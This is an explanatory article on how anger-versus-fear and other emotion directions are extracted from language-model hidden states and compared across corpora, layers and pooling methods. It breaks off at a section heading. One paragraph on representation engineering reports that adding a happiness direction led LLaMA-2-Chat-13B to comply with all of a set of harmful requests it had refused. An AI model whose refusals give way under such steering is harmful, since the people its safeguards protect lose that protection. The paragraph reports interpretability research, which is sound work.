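# Linear emotion directions in language models: how contrasts such as anger versus fear are extracted and compared across datasets

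## Hidden states, directions and emotion labels

A language model turns every text it processes into long lists of numbers, and texts with similar content tend to produce similar lists. These numbers also reflect the emotion in a text. A researcher can run a few hundred angry texts and a few hundred fearful texts through a model, average the numbers for each group, and subtract the fearful average from the angry one. The result is a direction that points from the region where fearful texts lie towards the region where angry texts lie. Researchers use these directions to measure emotion in text and to change the emotional tone of a model's output.

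The extracted direction depends on the texts as well as on the model. Reddit comments, news headlines and machine-generated stories all contain anger and fear, but they differ in length, vocabulary, subject and point of view. Each collection should yield roughly the same direction if that direction reflects how the model handles anger and fear in general, rather than features specific to one collection.

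### From text to hidden states

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token. This vector is the token's first hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer makes two additions to every hidden state. The first comes from attention, a mechanism that brings in information from earlier tokens in the text. The second comes from a small network that processes each token's hidden state separately. In simplified form:

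new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + network update

Each layer adds to the same 4,096 entries of the hidden state instead of replacing them. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In the sentence "She slammed the door", the token "door" starts with the same vector it would have in a furniture catalogue, but a few layers later its hidden state also carries information about the slamming.

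After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a probability for every possible next token. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write this step as

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

where λ(x) is the last hidden state for the text x, and γ(y) is a second vector that the model stores for the candidate word y. The dot is the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. A larger dot product means a more probable word.

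A text of 50 tokens has 50 hidden states at every layer, so representing the text as a single vector requires reducing them to one. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) averages them over all tokens. An emotion direction also depends on the layer it is taken from, so a description of one is incomplete without the layer. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) extracts emotion vectors at nearly every layer of two open models and checks whether the main axis of variation among the vectors matches human ratings of pleasantness. In Apertus-8B, which has 32 layers, there was almost no match in the first half of the model and a strong one later. In Gemma-4-E4B, which has 42 layers, the match peaked early and then faded.

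### Concepts as directions

Researchers usually propose that a concept such as anger corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed combination of many of the hidden state's 4,096 entries, so no single entry has to represent anger. Two operations make this proposal concrete.

Projection measures a concept in a hidden state h. If v is a vector of length 1 that points in the concept's direction, the dot product h · v tells how far h lies along that direction. Movement is supposed to change the concept by replacing h with h + cv, where c sets the strength. In a two-dimensional example with v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Adding 3v moves h to (3.8, 3.4) and raises the projection to 5.

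That rise follows from arithmetic and would happen with any v. Whether the model then writes angrier text depends on what the later layers do with the altered hidden state, so it has to be tested by experiment.

The general claim behind these operations is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its current form to a 2022 formulation. They distinguish a strong version, which covers all features, from a weak version, which covers some. The strong version has not held up. For instance, several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs at least two dimensions. The weak version is very hard to refute, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers.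 *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that the number of features a model can store and read linearly may grow exponentially with its number of neurons.

The hypothesis has two readings, and most of the confusion about emotion directions comes from running them together.

The claim that a model represents a concept linearly has two readings. The first is that some weights w and constant b exist for which w · h + b predicts the concept's label from the hidden state h with little error. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states. The second is that adding a vector to the hidden state changes the concept in the model's output. Researchers test this by steering, which means altering hidden states while the model runs. Lee and colleagues treat these as logically distinct claims, one about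 whether a representation forms and one about whether the model uses it. A probe can succeed on information that has no effect on the output.

A probe can also succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with its label. Park and colleagues give the example of a collection in which French texts are disproportionately about men. A probe trained on that collection to detect French may partly detect whether a text is about men. Similarly, a probe for anger could partly detect politics if the angry texts in its training corpus (a collection of texts with emotion labels) are mostly about politics.

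Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add a mathematical reason to distinguish a probe from a difference between hidden states. Multiplying all hidden states by an invertible matrix A rewrites them in new coordinates and turns a difference between two of them, v, into Av. To keep the same readings, the probe w has to become A⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A applied to w. Both are lists of 4,096 numbers, but they transform differently, and a good probe is not automatically a good steering vector. Park and colleagues proved that the two coincide if angles are measured in a suitable way. Their proof covers only the last layer, while experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list that mismatch as an open problem.

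### Cosine similarity

To compare two directions, researchers nearly always use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

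Suppose hidden states had two entries, and anger minus fear was (3, 4) in one corpus and (4, 3) in another. The dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Doubling the first vector to (6, 8) would leave the cosine at 0.96, because the formula divides by the vectors' lengths. Two corpora can therefore give the same direction even if the gap between angry and fearful texts is twice as wide in one of them.

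Cosine similarity depends on the coordinates. The vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are perpendicular, but stretching the first axis tenfold turns them into (30, 4) and (−40, 3), which have a cosine of about −0.98. Park and colleagues show that training does not fix the scale of each axis at the last layer, because one can stretch the hidden states, compensate in the word vectors and get exactly the same output probabilities. Yao and colleagues note that rotation and uniform rescaling preserve cosines, but uneven stretching does not. Two vectors from the same layer of the same model share one set of coordinates, so comparing them is well defined, but their cosine still depends partly on those coordinates.

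### Emotion categories and scales

Psychologists have two main ways of describing emotions, and work on language models has borrowed both.

One way to label emotions is to sort them into categories. The best-known list comes from the psychologist Paul Ekman, who proposed six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and enjoyment. Text corpora often replace enjoyment with joy or happiness, and some use much longer lists.

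The second places emotions on continuous scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, arousal from calm to excited, and dominance from powerless to in control. Albert Mehrabian's model uses all three, while James Russell's 1980 circumplex, which arranges emotions in a circle, uses only valence and arousal. Researchers can compare a language model with these scales using large tables of human ratings. Van der Ben and colleagues took their ratings from a lexicon that scores about 20,000 English words on all three scales.

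An emotion category can also be described by its valence and arousal. Sadness, for example, is low in valence and usually low in arousal. A direction that runs from sadness to joy will therefore contain a good deal of valence, and it may contain little else. Anger and fear are harder to separate because both are low in valence and high in arousal, and a model that represented only valence would barely distinguish them.

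Emotion labels can mean different things in different datasets. A label in a human-written corpus is usually somebody's judgement of the text, while a label in a model-generated corpus is the emotion the model was told to express. Reichman and colleagues, for example, used a synthetic corpus in which a model had rewritten neutral sentences to express each of several emotions. "Anger" may also refer to the writer of a comment, a character in a story or the likely reaction of a reader. These are related, but they need not affect a hidden state in the same way.

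### Early history of the idea

Before current language models existed, researchers had observed that differences between vectors carry meaning. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied a small recurrent network they had trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. The network stored one vector per word, and certain differences between these vectors were nearly constant. For example, "apple" minus "apples" was close to "car" minus "cars". Their most famous example was that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector very close to "queen".

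They tested this with questions such as "see is to saw as return is to what?" To answer this one, they computed the vector for "saw" minus "see" plus "return" and picked the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. On 8,000 grammatical questions, their best vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time. Guessing would be right far less than 1% of the time, so the regularity was real, although most answers were wrong.

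Later tests showed that such results depend heavily on the questions. Lee and colleagues cite GloVe, another set of word vectors, which scored 75% on one collection of analogies and less than 30% on a larger, more varied one. Unlike hidden states, word vectors don't change with the surrounding sentence, so "cold" has the same vector in a weather report and in a description of a hostile look.

In 2023 researchers applied the idea to emotions in a chat model, as part of an approach they named representation engineering. They had GPT-4 write more than 1,200 short scenarios for six emotions, without words that would give the emotion away, and recorded the hidden states of Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat-13B as it processed them. The hidden states clustered by emotion, more clearly in later layers. The researchers then extracted a direction for each emotion and added it back during generation. The model complied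 with all of a set of harmful requests that it otherwise refused when they added the happiness direction, and with none when they added the sadness direction. This was evidence for both readings of the hypothesis, but all the scenarios came from a single generated corpus.

In the same year, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction for sentiment, the simpler contrast between positive and negative, in models much smaller than today's. Their paper, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, had a further version in 2024. Lee and colleagues count it among the evidence for linear representation, citing its results on film reviews in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The effects of probing and steering were strongest in the middle layers. A direction extracted from film reviews may not carry over to other kinds of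 text.

The number of concepts studied has grown since then. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model.

### One label, two corpora

Lee and colleagues conclude from this history that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. They point out that two studies can use the same word for different features. One study of "gender" tested whether a fixed difference leads from "king" to "queen", while another examined gender bias in sentences about nurses.

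Subtracting the average hidden state for fear texts from the average for anger texts gives a direction that may differ between datasets, even when the model, layer and emotion labels are the same. For example, the corpora that Reichman and colleagues used include English Reddit comments and English news headlines. An angry Reddit comment is often the writer's own outburst at another user, while an angry headline briefly describes an event, with no "I" and often no angry person.

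## How a contrast vector is computed

Nearly every study computes the contrast between anger and fear by averaging the vectors for each emotion's texts and subtracting one average from the other. Studies differ a good deal in which texts and layer they use and how they reduce a text to one vector, and these choices can change the resulting direction.

### The formulas

Let h_i be the vector for text i at the chosen layer, and let N_e be the number of texts in the corpus with emotion label e. The average of their vectors is the centroid of that emotion:

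μ_e = (1/N_e) Σ h_i, summed over the texts with label e

The contrast vector is the difference between two centroids from the same corpus and layer:

c = μ_anger − μ_fear

Many studies first compute an emotion vector for each emotion. They average the centroids of all K emotions in the corpus and subtract that average from each one:

v_e = μ_e − m, where m = (1/K) Σ μ_k

Subtracting one emotion vector from another gives the contrast vector again, because m cancels:

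v_anger − v_fear = (μ_anger − m) − (μ_fear − m) = μ_anger − μ_fear

Suppose hidden states had only three entries. Two angry texts have the vectors (10, 3, 1) and (10, 1, 1), and two fearful texts have (10, −1, 2) and (10, −1, 4). The centroids are (10, 2, 1) for anger and (10, −1, 3) for fear, so subtracting fear from anger gives the contrast vector (0, 3, −2). The subtraction cancels the 10 that all four texts share. The angry texts have higher second entries and lower third entries than the fearful ones.

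With only these two emotions, m is (10, 0.5, 2) and the emotion vector for anger is (0, 1.5, −1). If the corpus also includes joy, with a centroid of (10, −4, −1), m becomes (10, −1, 1), the emotion vector for anger becomes (0, 3, 0) and the one for fear becomes (0, 0, 2). Their difference is still (0, 3, −2). Unlike an emotion vector, a contrast vector doesn't depend on which other emotions the corpus contains, which is useful when two corpora use different lists of labels.

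Any baseline subtracted from both centroids, such as the average of neutral texts, cancels out of the contrast. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) instead subtracts a different baseline from each of its eight emotions, the average of the other seven. This multiplies the contrast by 8/7, making it about 14% longer without changing its direction.

Scaling each emotion vector to length 1 before subtracting changes the direction of the contrast vector. In the example with joy, the scaled vectors are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their difference is (0, 1, −1), which has a cosine of 0.98 with the original contrast. The change is small here but can be larger when one emotion vector is much longer than the other.

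### Reducing a text to one vector

Pooling combines a text's hidden states into one vector. The last token's hidden state is a natural choice because attention draws only on earlier tokens, so no other token's state can reflect the whole text. But the model also uses this state to predict the next token, so it may depend heavily on how the text ends.

Averaging over all tokens avoids reliance on a single position, but *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out that it dilutes a signal that appears in only a few tokens. Max pooling, a third option, takes the largest value of each entry across the text. This preserves brief signals but makes the result sensitive to outliers.

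Comparisons between these methods do not agree on a winner:

- Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, separated positive from negative reviews, and true from false answers, better with the last token than with max pooling in all three models they studied.
- In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, which detects environmental, social and governance content, the last token worked best for the environmental task and max pooling for the other two.
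- *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found the last token unstable for descriptions of colours, while mean and max pooling behaved similarly.

*Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) provides the most relevant test for emotion. It used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and GoEmotions, a corpus of Reddit comments with emotion labels. Hidden states at the final position matched the labels substantially better than averaged hidden states did. Averaging over the full prompt gave an adjusted mutual information of 0.042, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the prompt directed the model towards the emotion in the comment, and the final position was where its answer would begin, so the last token of a bare comment may not work as well.

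Some researchers average over only the later part of a text. Sofroniew and colleagues start at the 50th token of each story, by which point the emotion should be apparent. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) uses nearly the same cut-off and discards stories shorter than 60 tokens. News headlines rarely reach 50 tokens, so a researcher who compares them with stories has to drop the cut-off or pool the two corpora differently. Pooling them differently could make the directions differ for reasons unrelated to emotion.

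### Choosing a layer

The separation between emotion vectors varies widely across layers. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, computed vectors for 20 emotions at four layers of SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model with 24 layers. The average cosine between pairs of emotions was 0.960 at layer 6, 0.357 at layer 12, 0.407 at layer 18 and 0.930 at layer 24. Jeong attributes the nearly identical directions at layer 6 to features of individual tokens, and those at layer 24 to next-token prediction. Based on these four layers of one model, Jeong used the middle layer of all the other models.

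A follow-up paper, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), compared all layers in each of 12 models and chose the layer with the lowest average cosine similarity between 21 emotion vectors. The chosen layers were between 25% and 58% of the way through the models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the chosen layer was 37.5% of the way through.

The lowest average cosine between pairs of emotion vectors does not reliably identify the layer that separates the emotions best. The vectors sum to zero because the average over all emotions has been removed. If 21 such vectors have equal lengths, the average cosine between pairs is exactly −1/20, however far apart the emotions are. The average can therefore differ between layers only because the vectors have unequal lengths.

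Other studies choose the layer by performance or fix it in advance. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* selects the layer where its emotion vectors best identify emotions in validation texts. Sadeghi and Becker fixed a depth of about 44% beforehand, and a later sweep over ten depths showed that the average probing score at that depth was within 0.004 of the best layer's score in each model. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly used a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that the pattern of similarities among emotions was fairly stable from the early-middle layers to the late ones.

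The choice of layer therefore seems to matter less within a broad middle-to-late range than at either end of the model. Gemma-4-E4B is one exception, since van der Ben and colleagues found its closest match with human ratings of pleasantness in the early layers.

### Paired and unpaired texts

Most human-written corpora are unpaired, meaning that the angry texts and the fearful texts are about different things. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* used 7,417 GoEmotions comments, each with a single emotion label. These comments don't include angry and fearful versions of the same text, so the contrast vector also reflects any difference in subject between the two groups.

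In the three-entry example, suppose political content adds 8 to the first entry of a text's vector. If 75% of angry texts and 25% of fearful texts are political, political content adds 6 to the anger centroid's first entry and 2 to the fear centroid's. The contrast changes from (0, 3, −2) to (4, 3, −2), and the cosine between these two vectors is only 0.67. Collecting more texts from the same source would not remove the imbalance.

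Paired corpora, such as the rewritten sentences that Reichman and colleagues used, avoid this by expressing different emotions about the same content. If a_i and f_i are the vectors for the angry and fearful versions of sentence i, a researcher can subtract within each pair and then average:

(1/n) Σ (a_i − f_i) = μ_anger − μ_fear

The result is the same difference of centroids as before. Pairing helps because the chosen texts cover each topic equally often under both labels, so the topic's average contribution cancels.

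Topic cancels completely only if topic and emotion add separately to the hidden state. Anger about a tax bill may differ from anger about a bereavement in ways that do not average out. Rewriting can also introduce new patterns. If a model adds exclamation marks to every angry version, the punctuation becomes part of the contrast, and pairing cannot remove it.

### Difference of means and probe weights

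The weights w of a logistic probe, trained to separate angry from fearful texts, offer another direction. It often differs from the contrast vector, because the contrast vector depends only on the centroids, while the probe weights also depend on how the texts scatter around them. Sadeghi and Becker give the relation for an idealised case in which both groups follow a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ. This matrix records how much each entry varies within a group and which entries vary together. The best possible probe then has the direction

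w = Σ⁻¹ (μ_anger − μ_fear)

The factor Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of entries that vary a lot among texts with the same emotion. For example, if the contrast is (0, 3, −2) and the entries vary independently with variances of 1, 1 and 4, the probe weights are (0, 3, −0.5), which have a cosine of 0.91 with the contrast.

The difference of means and the best probe's weights can differ more when entries vary together. Suppose hidden states have two entries, anger raises only the first, by 1, and text length raises both equally. If angry and fearful texts are equally long on average, the difference of means is (1, 0). When length varies a great deal, the best probe has weights close to (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry, which anger doesn't affect, cancels the effect of length.

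The two directions coincide if the scatter is equal in every direction. They diverge when it is uneven, which is the usual case in real hidden states. Sadeghi and Becker measured the effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They had fewer texts than the hidden states have entries, so Σ had no inverse, and they added a constant λ to its diagonal:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

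Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the centroids of the two groups, and I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives the difference of means, while a smaller one accounts more for the scatter. The researchers tested 13 values of λ and the difference of means on truthfulness and on sentiment in Yelp reviews. With the best values, a random text from the target group scored higher than one from the other group 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. However, directions closer to the difference of means were better for steering.

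They did not test emotion categories, and their directions come from the formula above. A trained logistic probe can behave differently. When there are fewer texts than vector entries, many sets of weights separate the two groups perfectly, and the probe's settings affect which set it finds.

A probe can also perform well on its own kind of data and poorly elsewhere. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a logistic probe to distinguish 15 emotions in model-written dialogues, including some in which a character hid an emotion or talked about something unrelated. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues ranged from 39% to 83% across five types of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for guessing. When they applied it to a large collection of natural documents, the highest-scoring passages had little recognisable emotional content. They suspect the probe overfitted to quirks of its training data. This failure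 is not evidence against logistic probes in general, because the researchers were looking for an emotional state that persists even when a character does not express it, which is harder to detect than expressed emotion.

The difference of means has a clear advantage over probe weights for comparing corpora. Two corpora can have the same difference of means and still yield different probe weights, because their texts vary in different ways around those means. A low cosine between two probes would then be little evidence that the model separates anger from fear differently in the two corpora.

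### Stories for 171 emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues computed Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotion vectors from stories the model wrote itself. They requested 12 one-paragraph stories for each pairing of 171 emotion words with 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, for a total of 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 overall. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and setting. In one angry story, a pine tree has crashed through the narrator's roof after a neighbour ignored three requests to trim it. The researchers checked ten randomly chosen stories for each of 30 emotions.

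This corpus falls between the paired and unpaired designs. The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, so topic differences should largely cancel, but no angry story is a rewrite of a fearful one. The researchers averaged each story's hidden states from the 50th token onwards, averaged the results over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the mean over all emotions.

They still found that features unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced the readings. To reduce this, they generated neutral dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, with a prompt that excluded all feelings and even pleasantries. They then computed the principal components of the hidden states for these dialogues, which are the directions along which the hidden states vary most. They kept enough components to account for 50% of the variance and removed them from each emotion vector:

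v′ = v − Σ (v · p_k) p_k

where each p_k is one component, scaled to length 1. In the example with politics, the contaminated contrast was (4, 3, −2). If neutral texts vary mainly along (1, 0, 0), this step restores (0, 3, −2). If they also vary along (0, 0, 1), it removes the third entry too and leaves (0, 3, 0), which discards part of the difference between anger and fear. The procedure cannot tell whether a direction that varies in neutral text also carries emotion.

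The correction had a modest effect. The researchers report that it removed some token-to-token fluctuation, and that their qualitative findings also held for the uncorrected vectors. They did not publish cosines between the corrected and uncorrected vectors.

van der Ben and colleagues adapted the recipe to open models on a much smaller scale, with nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral stories. They averaged over all tokens and removed the neutral components, but their formula does not subtract the mean over all emotions. For a contrast between two emotions, this omission makes no difference, since that mean would cancel. The small number of stories matters more, because nine stories leave much more room for the accidents of individual plots than 1,200 do.

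### One situation, six emotions

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a fully paired design. GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 neutral scenarios for each of eight everyday domains, such as work, travel and health, then gave each scenario a positive, a neutral and a negative outcome. The resulting 480 short descriptions contained no explicit emotion words.

The researchers gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct each description six times, each time instructing it to reply with a different emotion: anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. They took the hidden state at the last token of the input, before the reply began, and kept the cases where the reply expressed the requested emotion. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, with manual checks, and the success rate was 98.85%.

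For each description g and emotion e, they subtracted the average of the six versions:

d_(g,e) = h_(g,e) − (1/6) Σ h_(g,k), summed over the six emotions k

They averaged these differences over all descriptions, removed any remaining overall mean and scaled each vector to length 1. If all six versions of every description are present, the unscaled result equals the emotion vector defined earlier. Subtracting within groups can therefore change the result only because of the few descriptions that lost a version when a reply failed.

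The scaling matters more when computing a contrast from these vectors. The published anger and fear vectors each have length 1, so subtracting fear from anger generally gives a slightly different direction from the difference between the centroids.

Wang and colleagues extracted vectors at 56 points, one after the attention update and one after the network update in each of the model's 28 layers. Clusters for different emotions began to appear at layer 9 in plots of the hidden states. In layers 21 to 25, cosine similarities between vectors for the same emotion were nearly always above 0.90 and never below 0.85.

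The emotion vectors, however, were already perfectly separable at the first layer, probably because the instruction contains the emotion word and one round of attention is enough to carry information about that word to the last token. The design controls very well for topic, but the instruction still differs systematically between the six versions. The design also records activations when the model is about to write angrily, whereas most corpora contain angry text for the model to read. The vectors did produce the requested emotions in new situations when the researchers used them for steering, so they contain more than information about the emotion word.

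### Extraction in small models

Jeong's comparison tested whether such methods work in models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the generation method, the model wrote ten stories per emotion, and Jeong took the hidden state halfway through each one. In the comprehension method, the model read three prepared passages per emotion, and Jeong took the hidden state of the last token. Both methods used the middle layer. The table gives the average cosine between the vectors for pairs of 20 emotions, and a lower value means better separation. Base models have been trained only to predict text, and instruct models have also been trained to follow instructions.

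| Model | Generation | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B, instruct | 0.357 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 0.441 | 0.596 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.493 | 0.606 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 0.442 | 0.601 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 0.633 | 0.668 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.531 | 0.630 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.439 | 0.597 |

Generation gave the lower value in all seven models, by 0.147 on average. The methods also differed in the number of texts and the token position, so the advantage may not come from generation itself. The extremely large effect size that Jeong reports for SmolLM2 is inflated, because it comes from recomputing the average with one text left out at a time. The resulting averages barely vary because they share most of their texts.

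Jeong found no negative cosine between opposite emotions in any model, although happy and sad would be expected to point in opposite directions in a space organised by valence. The lowest values were 0.182 for loving and hostile, in the base version of Mistral 7B, and 0.322 for happy and sad, in SmolLM2. Jeong concluded that Anthropic's mean subtraction, applied to raw hidden states, does not produce emotion spaces organised by valence in small models. Jeong suggests that these models may lack the capacity for it, but adds that anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions, may hide a weak valence structure.

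The choice of baseline offers a simpler explanation. Jeong's formula subtracts the average for neutral stories, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues subtract the average over all emotions. In a hypothetical example, neutral texts lie at (0, 0), joy at (5, 2), pride at (5, 1), fear at (5, −1) and sadness at (5, −2). The first coordinate separates emotional from neutral text, and the second orders the emotions by valence. Measured from neutral, joy and sadness still have a cosine of 0.72 because they share the same large first coordinate. Subtracting the average over the four emotions, (5, 0), leaves (0, 2) for joy and (0, −2) for sadness, and their cosine becomes −1.

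Positive cosines between Jeong's vectors therefore do not show that valence is missing. Van der Ben and colleagues also found a strong match with human ratings of pleasantness in the later layers of Apertus-8B, which is evidence that at least models of about that size have the capacity to represent valence. Jeong's result concerns individual emotion vectors, whereas the contrast between happy and sad is the same with either baseline if the researcher subtracts one vector from the other before scaling them to length 1.

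Jeong's follow-up switched to the average over all emotions and examined how much other settings matter. For each version of the procedure, Jeong computed the cosine between every pair of emotions, then correlated the resulting lists. A correlation of 1 would mean that the emotions kept the same order of similarity. When the model generated its stories at 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision, the correlation between the two versions was 0.215 in Mistral 7B and 0.527 in Llama 3.1 8B. Lower precision can change an early word in a story and therefore everything after it, so the two runs may have averaged over different texts.

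Changing eight other settings together, including the token position, the layer and the baseline, gave correlations of only 0.019 and 0.033. Jeong describes one of the two conditions as 8-bit in the text but as 16-bit in a figure caption, so precision may also have changed. Jeong did not vary the eight settings separately, so it is unclear which of them caused the disagreement.

Two common tools for recording hidden states gave nearly identical emotion vectors from the same layer of Llama 3.2 3B, with an average cosine of 0.999998. A low cosine between contrasts from two studies is therefore unlikely to come from the recording tool, but it could easily come from different pooling, layers or prompts. A researcher has to process both corpora with the same settings before attributing a low cosine to the data.

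## What the anger and fear contrast contains

Anger and fear are both unpleasant and agitated, so subtracting the fear centroid from the anger centroid cancels most of what usually distinguishes emotions and leaves a small difference.

Anger and fear are both unpleasant, which makes anger versus fear a harder test than joy versus anger. If two corpora yield the same joy-minus-anger direction, it may capture only the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. A shared anger-minus-fear direction would be better evidence that the model organises emotions the same way in both corpora.

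### Human ratings of anger, fear and joy

Human ratings give a rough idea of how much the subtraction cancels. In 1977 the psychologists James Russell and Albert Mehrabian published average ratings of emotion words for valence, arousal and dominance. The table shows the values commonly cited from their work for anger and fear, on scales from −1 to 1, and the differences between the two emotions.

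| | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −0.51 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Fear | −0.64 | 0.60 | −0.43 |
| Joy | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Anger minus fear | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.68 |
| Anger minus joy | −1.27 | 0.11 | −0.10 |

Anger and fear have nearly the same arousal and similar valence, so they differ mainly in dominance, which accounts for 96% of the squared length of anger minus fear. This fits ordinary experience, because an angry person feels able to act against the cause of the emotion, while a frightened person feels powerless against it. Anger and joy, by contrast, differ almost entirely in valence.

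The two differences also have different lengths:

‖anger − fear‖ = √(0.13² + 0.01² + 0.68²) ≈ 0.69

‖anger − joy‖ = √(1.27² + 0.11² + 0.10²) ≈ 1.28

The vector for anger minus fear is about half as long as the one for anger minus joy. In a model that represented valence and arousal but not dominance, anger minus fear would be only a tenth as long as anger minus joy.

The contrast between two similar emotions is shorter, so the same flaw in a corpus changes its direction more. Suppose that the angry texts in one corpus are more political than the fearful ones, and that this adds 0.4 to the contrast in a direction unrelated to emotion. The cosine with the uncontaminated contrast then falls to 0.87 for anger minus fear. Adding the same amount to anger minus joy, which is a longer contrast, lowers the cosine only to 0.95.

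These figures are a prediction about models. The prediction could fail if a model gives dominance more or less weight than human raters do, or if it also separates anger from fear by features that the three scales leave out, such as blame in angry texts and danger in fearful ones.

### The main components in Llama 3.1

Principal components show which differences between emotions are largest inside a model. Reichman and colleagues computed them from the corpus of neutral sentences that a model had rewritten to express different emotions. The first component is the direction along which the sentences vary most, and each later one is at right angles to those before it.

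The researchers then ranked the emotion centroids along each component and interpreted it from the emotions near its ends. They offer these readings for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Component | One end | Other end | Suggested meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | happy, surprise, excitement | anger, fear | valence |
| 2 | fear, sadness | happy, surprise | dominance or perceived control |
| 4 | surprise, fear | happy, neutral | arousal or urgency |

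Anger and fear lie together on component 1, as the human ratings predict. The ratings also predict that a dominance component will separate them, but the written description of component 2 mentions only fear, so it does not establish that this component separates the two.

The label "dominance" for component 2 is also uncertain. The emotions at its ends would fit a second valence-like distinction equally well, since fear and sadness are unpleasant and happiness is pleasant. Surprise is an odd example of a high-control emotion. Anger would help decide between the two readings, because it should lie near happiness if the component is dominance and near fear if it is closer to valence.

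Reichman and colleagues are cautious about these names. They write that component 1 "strongly resembles" valence, that component 2 "appears to reflect" dominance and that component 4 "may correspond" to arousal. They describe the similarity to psychological scales as surface-level and add that many components blend several emotional signals. They based the names on the order of the emotions along each component and did not correlate the components with human ratings.

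The order is fairly stable. The researchers compared the rankings across layers with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the average correlations were 0.87, 0.83 and 0.80 for the first three components. With the finer labels of GoEmotions, the corpus of Reddit comments, they were 0.92, 0.74 and 0.73. Comparisons between this Llama model and four others gave averages from 0.73 to 0.86.

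Some of this agreement is to be expected. A component has no natural sign, so the researchers flipped components where necessary to make the layers consistent. If the sign is always chosen to make the correlation positive, random orders of nine emotions average about 0.3. Neighbouring layers also share most of their content, because each layer adds to the same residual stream. The reported correlations are still well above 0.3, but they show only that the order of the emotions persists across layers, not that the component is labelled correctly.

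Reichman and colleagues also measured how well single neurons pick out each emotion. They counted a neuron as selective for an emotion if, at least 90% of the time, it had a higher activation on a text with that emotion than on a text without it. In an average layer, 98% of neurons were selective for sadness and 48% for fear. Information about emotion is therefore spread widely through the model, though less widely for fear than for sadness.

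### Valence and arousal in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues used many more emotions. They computed the principal components of their 171 emotion vectors and compared these components with human ratings. The first component accounts for about 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for about 15% and runs from serene, reflective states to angry and playful ones.

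For the 45 emotions that also appear in Russell and Mehrabian's ratings, the first component correlates with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66. In some layers, arousal is spread over the second and third components. The researchers regard these results as a check that the vectors carry emotional meaning, and they expect a simple word-embedding model to show a similar structure.

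When the researchers sorted the emotion vectors into ten clusters, anger fell in one cluster with hostility and frustration, while fear and anxiety fell together in another.

### The same analysis in an open base model

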